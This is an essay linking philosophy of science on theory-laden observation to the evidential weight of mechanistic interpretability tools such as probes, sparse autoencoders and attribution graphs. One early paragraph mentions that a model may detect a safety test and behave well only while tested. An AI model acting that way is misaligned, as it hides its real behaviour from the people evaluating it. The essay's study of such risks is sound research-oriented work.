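# Theory-laden observation and the evidential standing of mechanistic interpretability findings

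## Background: observation, instruments and the inside of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers design the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but nobody writes the resulting computation, and in most cases nobody understands it. Researchers today mainly study the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

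Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because behavioural tests have limits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give identical answers through quite different computations, one of them brittle, and that a model may detect a safety test and behave well only during the test. Someone who could follow the computation might be able to tell these cases apart.

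Interpretability researchers often report that a model "represents" something, such as the colour blue or the truth of a statement. They recorded a table of numbers and usually looked at it only after a tool had processed it. Getting from the table to the claim requires assumptions about the tool. If those assumptions are wrong, the claim may describe the tool instead of the model. Older sciences have had the same problem with their instruments, including the thermometer.

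### A thermometer reading as evidence

A nurse writes "38.9" on a chart. Strictly, the number is a fact about the thermometer. It becomes evidence about the patient only if the thermometer responds to heat in the way its maker supposed, the nurse left it in place long enough, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) makes the further point that a false assumption of this sort undermines the reading even if the person using it never thought about it. Observation is theory-laden in this sense: its content, description or reliability depends on assumptions that the observer or instrument brings to it. (The idea is associated with the philosophers Norwood Hanson and Thomas Kuhn.)

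The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes between an indication, which is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display, and an outcome, which is a claim about the object being measured, such as "the mass is 20 ± 1 grams". The same indications can support different outcomes, depending on which outside influences the investigator allows for and how they treat the noise.

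Thermometers that use different liquids can disagree widely. Suppose thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 °C in freezing water and 100 °C in boiling water. According to NYU lecture notes based on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To tell which is right, we need the law that relates a liquid's volume to its temperature, but to test that law, we would already have to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws").

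In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault partly solved this problem. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, two mercury thermometers made from different glass read 360.5 °C and 354.0 °C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to roughly 340 °C. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, but not proof that they were correct, since another type might have passed the same test and still disagreed with them.

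### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward (1988) point out in *Saving the Phenomena* that scientists estimate the melting point of lead, about 327 °C, from many readings and do not observe it. The experimenter puts powdered lead in a thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and takes a reading when the tube changes colour. The sensor does not touch the lead, the experimenter may miss the exact moment when melting begins, and the lead may be impure. Repeated trials therefore give slightly different readings, even after the experimenter has removed every systematic error. If the remaining errors are independent, similar in size, as likely to be positive as negative, and additive, the readings will follow a roughly normal distribution and their mean will be a good estimate of the melting point. The published result might be 327.5 ± 0.1 °C, which need not match any single reading.

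Bogen and Woodward distinguish data, the particular records that an instrument produces, from phenomena, the stable facts that investigators infer from them. Here the readings are data and the melting point is a phenomenon. A theory of lead's molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 °C, but not why one reading came out a little high, because too many passing causes affected that reading.

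A phenomenon should be detectable with more than one kind of apparatus, even though each produces its own kind of data. Bogen and Woodward's best example is the weak neutral current, a type of interaction between subatomic particles detected in 1973. At CERN, the European laboratory, the data were about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks, of which roughly 100 seemed to show the effect. At a second laboratory, NAL, the data were electronic records of discharges in particle detectors, and physicists counted 8 out of about 330 from the crucial run as evidence. A fault in the photography could hardly have produced the discharges. If an alleged phenomenon appears in only one very specialised body of data, or changes a good deal with the details of the procedure, Bogen and Woodward would suspect an artefact, which is a result that comes from the method or preparation and that investigators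 mistake for a property of what they are studying.

They had little patience with the debate about theory-laden observation, because calling the mean of the thermometer readings "theory-laden" does not help an experimenter who needs to know how large the error is. This seems right, and it is a reason to examine the assumptions of particular tools rather than argue about observation in general.

Some instruments require many more assumptions than a thermometer. To make a coloured brain map by functional magnetic resonance imaging, researchers record radio signals from protons in the body, estimate blood oxygen from the signals, estimate the activity of nerve cells from the oxygen, and assign the colours. At the end, they see only the colours. Most interpretability results are more like the brain map than a thermometer reading.

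### The parts of a language model

When a language model is given "The colour of a clear sky is" and continues with "blue", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, perhaps 4,096 of them. These lists then pass through a series of layers, typically several dozen, which update them. The list at each token's position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

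Nearly all such models are transformers, whose layers each have two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head could bring information from "sky" forward to the final "is". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a simple function to every entry (in the original design, one that turns negative numbers into zero), and compresses the result to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value for a given token is its activation. Researchers also use "activation" loosely for any intermediate value in the network, including those in the residual stream.

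Each component adds its output to the stream. If we leave aside some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h′ is the stream just after the attention heads have made their addition. It follows that the stream at any layer is the original token list plus everything that the components have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single head or MLP contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token it knows, and here "blue" should come out near the top.

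### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input or computation that researchers take a network to represent, such as the presence of the colour blue. In the simplest case, which Barez and colleagues use as an illustration, one neuron is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Raising or lowering its activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. More often, researchers identify a feature with a direction in activation space, which is a fixed set of proportions among the activations of many neurons.

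Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that some researchers use "feature" for a property and others for the thing inside the network that represents it. Philosophers call these the content and the vehicle of a representation. A researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other, for example by finding a direction that the model uses but giving it the wrong name.

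Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, a network with two neurons might represent three features: blue, Tuesday and an open bracket. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so the network places the three directions 120 degrees apart. When only blue is present, the measurement along the blue direction is 1. When only Tuesday is present, it is −0.5, which the network can ignore by treating negative values as zero. When both are present, it is 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together. Each neuron now responds to several unrelated features, which researchers call polysemanticity. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, and Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

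A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher could train a probe to distinguish activations from sentences that mention something blue from activations from sentences that do not. Success means that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats probes as clues that do not by themselves provide a mechanistic explanation.

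Researchers must choose a concept such as "blue" before they train a probe, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which may be active at once. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a latent is most active and labels it "blue" if most of them are about blue things.

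A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. For the sky sentence, it might consist of an attention head that brings information about the sky to the last position and a few MLP neurons that use this information to make "blue" more likely.

Probes and SAEs only describe activations. To find out whether the model uses what they pick out, researchers intervene by changing an internal value and observing the effect. In ablation, they remove the value. If deleting the supposed blue direction makes "blue" a much less likely answer, the model was probably relying on it. In patching, they swap in a value from another run. They might save an activation while the model processes "The colour of fresh grass is", insert it into the run about the sky, and check whether the answer changes to "green". In steering,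 they add a direction to the activations. For instance, they might add the blue direction while the model processes "My new car is" and check whether "blue" becomes a more likely next word.

### Full access and uncertain description

Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena carries over fairly well to neural networks. The activations are data from one model on particular prompts, and a neuron's value at "sky" can change with the wording of the sentence before it. "This model has a feature for blue" and "this circuit answers questions about colour" are claims about phenomena, and they should hold across different prompts and, ideally, different tools.

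SAE latents are harder to classify. A latent's value is a number that a second network, the SAE, computes from the model's activations, so in measurement terms it is an indication, a state of the instrument. Treating it as a fact about the model requires assuming that the model's computation divides up the way the SAE divides it.

Unlike the lead experiment, measurements of a neural network have no scatter of readings to average away. Running the same prompt through the same model twice gives the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding effects on some hardware. The errors that matter come from the choice of prompts, the choice of tool and settings, and the label a researcher gives the result, and repeating an identical analysis does not remove them.

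Neural networks are unusual objects of study because a researcher who has the weights can record every internal value exactly and change any of them at will. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this degree of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems". Outsiders often lack this access to commercial models and can only supply inputs and see outputs. For a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million values in the stream alone, and no one can make sense of them just by reading them.

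The difficulty lies in describing how the network works. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Even the first step is unsolved, because the obvious parts, such as neurons and attention heads, often have no single function. Small networks can be hard to describe too. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, instead of adding and carrying as people would. The researchers could inspect every weight, but they understood the method only in retrospect.

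The field has also not settled what a finished description should look like, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Williams and colleagues doubt that each network has one true set of parts to discover, though many researchers talk as if it does. The best way to divide up a network might depend on whether one wants to control its outputs or detect deception, much as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level.

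I find no conflict between this pluralism and strict testing.

However a researcher divides a network into parts, the division should imply a prediction about what will happen when someone ablates, patches or steers one of them, and that prediction can turn out false. A description that would fit any set of activations equally well gives no information about the model.

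## When theory in observation is harmful and when it is not

Anyone who reads an instrument relies on theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued this in the early twentieth century with a story about a visitor to a laboratory. The visitor watches a physicist push metal pins into small holes while an iron bar swings back and forth and a mirror on the bar reflects a spot of light onto a scale. When the visitor asks what is going on, the physicist answers that they are measuring the electrical resistance of some spools of wire, without mentioning the bar or the mirror. The visitor would need a course in electricity to understand the answer.

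Duhem holds in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that physicists always have two versions of their apparatus in mind. They handle the one made of glass and metal, but they reason about a schematic version that theory puts in its place. Similarly, an interpretability researcher handles tables of numbers but reasons about features.

Duhem therefore held that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. The physicist F. E. Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener calculated that, if so, two beams should produce a particular pattern of light and dark bands. He looked for the bands, did not find them, and rejected Neumann's proposition. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light, and Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposition was consistent with the result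 if potential energy measures brightness instead. The experiment showed that at least one of the assumptions behind Wiener's prediction was false, but not which one.

Suppose a researcher ablates an SAE latent labelled "blue" and the model still answers "blue" to the sentence about the clear sky. This result alone does not show whether the label is wrong, the SAE divided the activations badly, or another part of the model compensated for the ablation.

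### Tycho, Kepler and the planet Uranus

*Patterns of Discovery* (Hanson, 1965; first published 1958) extended the argument from instruments to the naked eye. Hanson imagines the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler on a hill at dawn. Tycho believes that the sun circles the earth, and Kepler believes that the earth moves and the sun stays still. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing.

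Hanson accepts that Kepler and Tycho, watching the sun at dawn, see the same thing in one sense. The same light reaches their eyes, and both might draw the same yellow-white disc above a green horizon. But he denies that they differ only in how they then interpret it. His example is a line drawing of a cube, which looks at one moment like a box from above and at the next like a box from below. The lines do not change and the viewer does not stop to reason about them, yet the viewer's experience is organised differently each time. Hanson calls this side of seeing "seeing as".

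Hanson argues that seeing something involves knowing how it would behave, which he calls "seeing that". Someone who sees an X-ray tube sees that it would smash if it fell on stone. At dawn, Tycho sees that the sun is starting its daily trip around the earth, while Kepler sees that the earth is turning them back towards the sun.

Another of Hanson's examples is closer to interpretability. Two biologists look at a stained cell. One sees a Golgi body, an organ of the cell, and the other sees a clot left by poor staining. The first asks why this stain should produce artefacts when biologists find all the other organs by staining too. The two could not settle the argument by looking harder at the slide.

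In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) looked for similar effects in the history of science. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. At first, people reported the wrongly coloured cards as ordinary ones. They needed repeated exposures before they said that something looked wrong, and more before they described the cards correctly.

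Kuhn compares this with the discovery of Uranus. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times in places where Uranus must have been. One of the best observers saw it on four nights in a row in 1769 and did not notice that it had moved. Twelve years later William Herschel, using a better telescope, saw that it had a disc, which was unusual for a star. He watched it move and announced that he had found a comet. Attempts to fit a comet's orbit failed for several months before another astronomer, Anders Lexell, suggested that it was a planet. Astronomers were now ready to find more planets, and they then identified twenty small ones in fifty years with standard instruments.

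Kuhn concludes that after a scientific revolution scientists see new things when they look at old objects, and that we may want to say they respond to a different world, though he does not think the objects themselves change. He thinks the playing-card experiment can only suggest that scientific observation works the same way, because the experimenter knows what is printed on the card, and nobody has the same knowledge of what a working scientist is observing. Interpretability researchers are better placed than astronomers here, because they can train a network to contain something they chose and check whether their colleagues find it.

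### Perception, meaning and trust

These arguments support three claims that people often confuse. The first is that what people believe affects what they see. The second is that words in an observation report, such as "planet" or "temperature", get part of their meaning from a theory. The third is that nobody can use an instrument's reading as evidence without relying on some theory of the instrument. Hanson and Kuhn argue mainly for the first two claims, and Duhem for the third.

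All three can apply to a researcher who reads the twenty passages on which an SAE latent is most active and labels it "blue". If the researcher expected to find colours, they may not notice that most of the passages are also about the sea. The label's meaning depends on whether they use "blue" for the colour, the word or a sad mood. They also trust that the SAE has grouped passages that the model itself treats alike.

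The claim about perception does not apply to the latent's value on one passage, say 7.3, because a program computes it by multiplying and adding numbers, and no expectations enter the calculation. The claim about meaning does not apply either until somebody attaches a word to the number. The claim about trust does apply, because the number comes from the SAE, a tool. If a language model writes the label, the label is also a tool's output, and its reliability depends on how well that model describes text.

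The remedies differ as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a dispute between the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson over whether certain elements give off particles under radioactive bombardment. Assistants in both laboratories watched a screen for faint flashes, but only Pettersson's saw them. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, visited Pettersson's laboratory and secretly switched the equipment between its normal state and one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at close to the same rate in both states.

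One could test the readers of SAE latents by slipping in randomly chosen sets of passages and seeing whether the readers still find a theme. This would catch wishful reading but not a badly designed SAE.

### Fodor and Churchland on illusions

In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) defended a form of theory-neutral observation. He claimed that two people with the same perceptual psychology will generally observe the same things when given the same stimulation, however much their theories differ. *Perception and Observation Unladened*, by Votsis, explains that one of Fodor's reasons was that some illusions persist. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who knows they are equal. Fodor inferred that early visual processing uses built-in assumptions that a person's other beliefs cannot alter.

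He also resisted the claim about meaning. The word "white" may get its meaning from its connection with white things, in which case people with very different theories of light can mean the same thing by it.

Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, disputed the psychology. People can switch between ways of seeing an ambiguous drawing at will. If they look at a folded card with one eye and imagine the fold pointing towards them, even the colours seem to change, because a faint shadow now looks like a difference in the card itself. People who wear inverting lenses adjust within about a week, although knowing how the lenses work does not help them at first. The Müller-Lyer illusion is usually explained by a learned habit of correcting for distance, so people raised differently might not see it.

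Churchland also replied that people who see by means of the same fixed assumptions will agree even if those assumptions are false. He called this "a universal dogmatism". This reply matters more for interpretability than his other one, and it works even if Fodor was right about vision. Fodor (1988) answered that nobody had promised to guarantee truth, and that the question was when people with different theories can still agree on what they observe.

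Agreement among researchers can show only a limited amount. If ten people read the same passages and all label them "blue", the label is probably not just one reader's personal impression. But their agreement is very little evidence that the SAE divided the activations correctly, because all ten relied on the same SAE's division.

### Theory-laden evidence can be good evidence

Philosophers have become less worried about theory in observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the assumptions behind a result do no obvious harm if they are correct, and that a number in a notebook would be useless without them. Elisabeth Lloyd finds "no pristine separation of model and data". Jim Bogen argues that evidence that includes scientists' judgements is often more informative than pure evidence could be. Helen Longino holds that even the original data depend on what researchers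 chose to collect and how they organised it. Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer fits this view, since Regnault relied on plenty of physics to build his air thermometers and still had a good reason to prefer them.

Evidence can also remain useful after scientists abandon the theory they used to produce it. The chemist Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test a gas by adding "nitrous air" to it over water and measuring how far the water level changed. Priestley thought this measured phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. Lavoisier later gave up phlogiston and decided the test measured oxygen, but he went on reporting the same water levels. Recorded activations could likewise remain useful after a change of theory about features, though a list of labelled latents might not.

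### A working test

Anyone who objects to a result because it rests on a theoretical assumption therefore has to find out what difference that assumption made to the result.

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching oil drops, and he assumed that charge comes in equal units. The philosopher James Woodward points out that this assumption did not guarantee his result, since Millikan might well have found charges that were not multiples of a common unit. But Millikan also left a drop from April 1912 out of his published results. He wrote "Publish" beside the data, then calculated a charge that disagreed with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". If he had left out every drop that disagreed, his published charges would have agreed with each other whether or not his theory was true.

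Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether, a medium that physicists thought carried light. They assumed that the arms of their apparatus did not change length as the earth moved, an assumption that was later disputed. Ronald Laymon showed that if they had assumed the arms contracted, they would have calculated the same prediction, apart from terms too small to matter.

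These cases suggest a working test. Dependence on theory is harmful if people can't interpret the result without the assumption they are testing, or if the tool would have produced a similar result had the claim been false. The first condition doesn't apply to Michelson, who made an assumption that later came under test, because his result did not depend on it.

Circular readings are easy to miss because the same reading can be harmless in another setting. Someone who measures a battery's voltage to light a bulb relies on the theory of the voltmeter, and Duhem saw nothing wrong with this. But a physicist who doubts that theory cannot settle the doubt with the same reading. Fodor similarly remarks that psychologists say they "observed" a reaction time only as long as nobody suspects the clock is broken.

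Sometimes researchers have to interpret an observation using the theory it is meant to test, but they can still check for errors. Physicists use general relativity to work out the masses of colliding black holes from gravitational waves. If the theory were wrong about such collisions, they could mistake its effect on the waves for a difference in mass. So they subtract the predicted signal from the data and check that only noise remains. They also check that the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal give the same masses. Neither check proves the theory, but either could have revealed an error in it.

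The problem of a tool that gives much the same result either way has a simple mathematical form. By Bayes' rule, a result changes the odds on a claim as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose a labelling method finds a convincing label for a latent 90% of the time when the latent matches something in the model, and 80% of the time when it does not. A convincing label then multiplies the odds of a match by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises a probability of 50% to about 53%. For Pettersson's assistants this ratio was close to 1, so the flashes they reported provided almost no evidence.

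### A harmless case and a harmful one

Suppose a researcher claims that the activations at layer 12 of a model carry information about whether a sentence mentions something blue. They train a linear probe on 1,000 sentences, half of which mention something blue. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence as mentioning something blue if the total is high enough. It then correctly classifies 94% of 1,000 new sentences about different objects. Half of these also mention something blue, and there is no other obvious difference between the two halves.

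This result depends on theory, since the researcher chose the concept, wrote the sentences and assumed that a weighted sum would be enough. The dependence is harmless because the probe would have scored about 50% on the new sentences if the activations had carried no such information, and one can read the score without assuming that the information is there.

The same score would be weak evidence that the model *uses* the information, since the probe could score 94% on a model that ignores it.

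Now suppose the researcher trains an SAE with 4,000 latents on the same activations and finds one for blue. They train another with 32,000 latents and find four, for blue skies, blue clothes, blue paint and sadness. They report that the model has four separate concepts of blue. When several latents in a larger SAE replace one in a smaller SAE, this is called feature splitting. Williams and colleagues note that the number of features researchers find depends on their own choices, and that researchers lack a principled way to decide between the results.

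The report of four concepts fails both parts of the working test. Reading four latents as four concepts assumes that the larger SAE divides the activations as the model does, which is what the researcher is claiming. The SAE might also have produced four latents even if the model had only one concept. Its training favours descriptions in which few latents are active, and with 28,000 extra latents it could split a single concept according to the surrounding words.

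The researcher could make a claim that is easier to refute. If the model treats blue skies and blue clothes separately, ablating the latent for blue skies should make "blue" less likely after "The colour of a clear sky is" but have little effect on the probability of "blue" in a sentence about a policeman's shirt.

### Philosophers on interpretability as a science

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts, so they do not consider feature splitting a failure in itself. One concept of blue might be right for some purposes and four for others.

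Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), by contrast, argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a model's internal workings amount to an explanation of its behaviour, that this explanation is unique, and that researchers should try to recover it. They call interpretability a "strange science", in which researchers can access a model's numbers but still have to posit the features they want to know about, as physicists posited subatomic particles.

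Under one definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer match the model's activations there. Matching the model's answers is not enough. This standard is demanding, but researchers still have to decide which quantity in the explanation corresponds to which activations. If they may choose any correspondence, however complicated, a match is poor evidence because a poor explanation can match too.

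The working test does not depend on who is right about uniqueness, since both sides can reject a result that the tool would have produced anyway. They disagree when two different divisions of a model both pass the test. Williams and colleagues can accept both, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi would want to know which is closer to the model's own explanation.

Some conflicts are harder to attribute to different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams who analysed the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that both appeared valid. The proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other, so at least one team was wrong about something.

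To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect criteria from the philosophy of science. One comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where k(E) measures how complex the explanation is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. This gives a partial answer to Duhem. A researcher whose ablation fails can always save the explanation by adding a backup component, but the addition makes k(E) larger, and it has to earn its place by predicting the data better. The weak point is the choice of k. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss several measures of simplicity and admit that they can rank the same explanations differently.

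Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, writes about scientists who use machine learning to study things like particles and proteins, but the argument also applies to interpretability. Andrews argues that no method of learning from data can be free of theory, because people bring in theory when they frame the problem, choose the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Some scientists and philosophers describe machine learning as a way to find patterns without theory, so that the data "speak for themselves", which Andrews calls the theory-free ideal. When people ignore the theory they have brought in, they mistake statistical artefacts for structure and arbitrary choices for discoveries.

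This mistake is easier to make with SAEs than with probes. Nobody specifies blue when training an SAE, so a latent for blue can seem to come straight from the model. But the latent also depends on the researchers' choice of layer, texts, number of latents and how strongly to limit the number active at once, and on their assumption that features are directions that add together. Without a record of these choices, a reader cannot apply the working test to the "blue" latent.

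## Identifying the assumptions built into each interpretability tool

### Probes

A linear probe requires fewer choices than the other common tools. To train a probe for the concept "blue", for example, the researcher supplies activations from one layer and a label for each text. The results are a direction, which is the probe's list of weights, and a score on new texts.

The score is evidence about blue only if the labels are right and the two groups of texts differ in no other way that a weighted sum could pick up. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: if the honest texts in a training set are also more formal, a probe trained to detect honesty may detect formality instead, and the score will look the same.

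Interpreting a probe's direction requires the stronger assumption that the model uses that direction. Suppose two activations both rise by 1 whenever a text mentions something blue. Probes that read only the first, only the second, or the average of the two will all get the same score, even though the model may use only one of the activations.

A low probe score is ambiguous as well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two rarely active features that are stored in a single number. A decoder that can turn negative values into zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each. A failed linear probe therefore shows that a weighted sum could not extract the information, but it may still be there.

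Even a property that is easy to read may have very little effect on a model's predictions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text. Ablating a French neuron raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

### The SAE objective

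To train an SAE, a researcher supplies activations from one layer over a large body of text, with no labels. The SAE computes its latents f from the activations a, and then computes an approximation â of the activations from the latents:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, normally of length 1, and the SAE adds these directions together in proportion to the latents' values. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

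$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term of the SAE's training loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. In a TopK SAE, the researcher drops the penalty and instead chooses a number k, and only the k largest latents stay active for each token. A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold for each latent and a penalty on the number of active latents.

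The result is a dictionary of directions and a set of latent values for any text. Researchers usually take each direction to be one of the model's own features. This is true only if the features are directions that add together, few of them are active at once, and the training texts show them in enough different combinations.

Some features may not be single directions. Several studies have found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can cover such a curved shape with several latents, each active on one stretch of it. Someone who reads the latents one at a time would find a few separate concepts and miss the circle.

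The type of SAE also affects which concepts it finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, while TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ by angle and that each occupies the same number of dimensions. In tests on artificial data and on real activations, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit these assumptions. Two researchers who study the same model with different SAEs may therefore report different concepts without either having made a mistake.

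### Two properties in one latent

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note that nobody could separate two features that always occur together in the data. They imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree".

Suppose a model has a direction t for trees and a direction s for sidewalks, which are perpendicular and each have length 1. Every training text that mentions either a tree or a sidewalk mentions both. The activations for these texts are then t + s, ignoring constant terms.

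An SAE with separate latents for t and s would give each the value 1 and incur a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single latent pointing halfway between t and s would give that latent the value √2 and incur a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both would rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the merged latent because its penalty is lower. In a TopK SAE, merging frees one of the k places.

The top texts for this latent are all about trees on streets, and a researcher might label it "street trees". The reconstruction error is zero, so it would not reveal any problem with that label.

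The mistake shows up only when one property occurs without the other. For a text about a forest, the activations are t alone. If the SAE encodes and decodes along the same merged direction, the latent's value is about 0.71, half its usual value. The reconstruction is ½t + ½s, which halves the tree component and adds a sidewalk component, even though the text never mentioned a sidewalk.

If the researcher adds plenty of texts about forests and treeless streets, an SAE with two latents and a small penalty will do better by separating trees from sidewalks. But an SAE with three latents can have one for trees, one for sidewalks and one for both together, because the third lowers the penalty on texts that mention both. The researcher would then count three concepts, although the model has had two all along and only the SAE's training texts and number of latents have changed.

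### Dictionary width and training data

An SAE can mix properties that only sometimes occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial activations built from two features. The second feature occurred only when the first did, and then only a fifth of the time. The latent should have tracked the first feature, but its direction also contained about a quarter as much of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help. They call this hedging, and it happens when an SAE has too few latents. In SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2b with between 128 and 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse in the narrower SAEs and never disappeared.

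A wider SAE is prone to a different error, called absorption. A latent for American cities might be inactive on New York and Detroit because each of those cities has its own latent, and activating the general one as well would increase the sparsity penalty. So narrowing the SAE to reduce absorption increases hedging.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about width. They trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. This is good evidence that many latents are not accidents of one width or one dataset. It is weaker evidence that they are the model's own units, since all these SAEs assume that features are sparse and add together.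 (SAEs that differ only in their random starting values also disagree about some latents.)

Mathematicians have worked out when a dictionary is identifiable, meaning that only one dictionary fits the evidence. A theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires that each data point contain few features and that different features rarely occur together. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists four conditions: low reconstruction error, dense sampling, sufficiently distinct concepts and varied combinations of those concepts. A researcher can measure reconstruction error, but checking the conditions on the features in a real language model would require already knowing the features.

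### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes activations at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder approximates an MLP's computation by predicting its output from its input through a large set of sparse latents. Researchers can then trace how one latent affects another without going through the MLP's hard-to-interpret neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They then replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoders. For the small model, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. (They had left out prompts that the model got wrong or found very easy.)

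That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so they build a "local replacement model" for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back whatever the transcoders missed:

$$y_\ell = \hat{y}_\ell + e_\ell$$

Here y is the real MLP output, ŷ is the transcoders' prediction and e is the error. The local replacement also keeps some rescaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions, at their values from the original run. It then gives exactly the same output as the model.

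The exact match is not evidence that the transcoders work well. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also produce an exact match, because the error term would contain the entire MLP output.

The researchers draw an attribution graph from the local replacement. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node adds to another. When Haiku is given 36 + 59, for example, one path estimates the rough size of the sum, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces by 20% the share of behaviour that the graph explains.

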